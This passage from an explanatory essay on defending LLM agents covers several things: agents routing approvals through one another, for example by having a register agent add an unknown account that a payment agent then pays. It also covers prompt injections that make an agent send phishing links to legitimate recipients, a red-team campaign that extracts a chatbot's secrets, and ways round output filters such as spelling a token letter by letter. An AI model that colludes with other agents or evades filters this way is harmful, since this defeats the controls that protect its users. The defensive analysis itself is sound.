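A second AI agent is not a substitute for the manager. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) studies a design in which separate components draft an action, judge it, carry it out and later audit the log. According to an industry analysis cited in the paper, this separation fails when agents can route approvals through one another. For example, a payment agent that can't pay an unknown account might ask the agent that maintains the supplier register to add the account, and then pay it.

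### Checking what the agent sends out

A permitted action can still carry harmful text. In 21 of the 51 successful attacks on ROPE, the agent sent a message to a legitimate recipient but included content from the attacker, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. ROPE approved the recipient but had no rule for the message's content.

Ordinary software can examine such text before it leaves. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested this in April with a chatbot whose instructions contained three secrets, including a login token. A second model attacked the chatbot up to 5,000 times in a campaign and revised its attacks after seeing the replies. Five defences, among them stern instructions and an input filter, each held for between 39 and 277 rounds of ten attacks before a near-complete leak. An output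 filter, which blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper gives this as the total for six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. The figure fits three runs of one setup.)

The task was very narrow. The filter was given the exact strings to look for, and the attackers typed into a chat window instead of planting text in documents. A reply counted as a leak only if it repeated the secrets, the chatbot's name or a run of words from its instructions. The filter blocked the same kinds of text, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply spelling out the login token letter by letter would have passed the filter and not counted as a leak. They work for or with a company that sells this kind of testing.

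The defences other than the output filter did better in one test than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the researchers combined all of these defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks got something out of the chatbot, but the attacks' low scores show that none obtained a secret.

An output filter would give an invoice agent only limited protection. It can reliably stop an email that contains a supplier's account number in its usual form, but an embedded instruction could tell the agent to write the number in words. Keeping confidential data away from the agent is safer. For instance, the payment tool can hold the bank login so that no model receives it.

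Software can check an agent's output much more strictly when everything the agent may send is specified in advance. Most emails to suppliers confirm that an invoice has arrived, ask for a missing order number or give a payment date. The company can write these as templates and let the agent choose one, while software fills in the invoice number and takes the address from the supplier register. The agent then can't insert a phishing link or another supplier's prices, because it writes no free text. A clerk can write any unusual replies.
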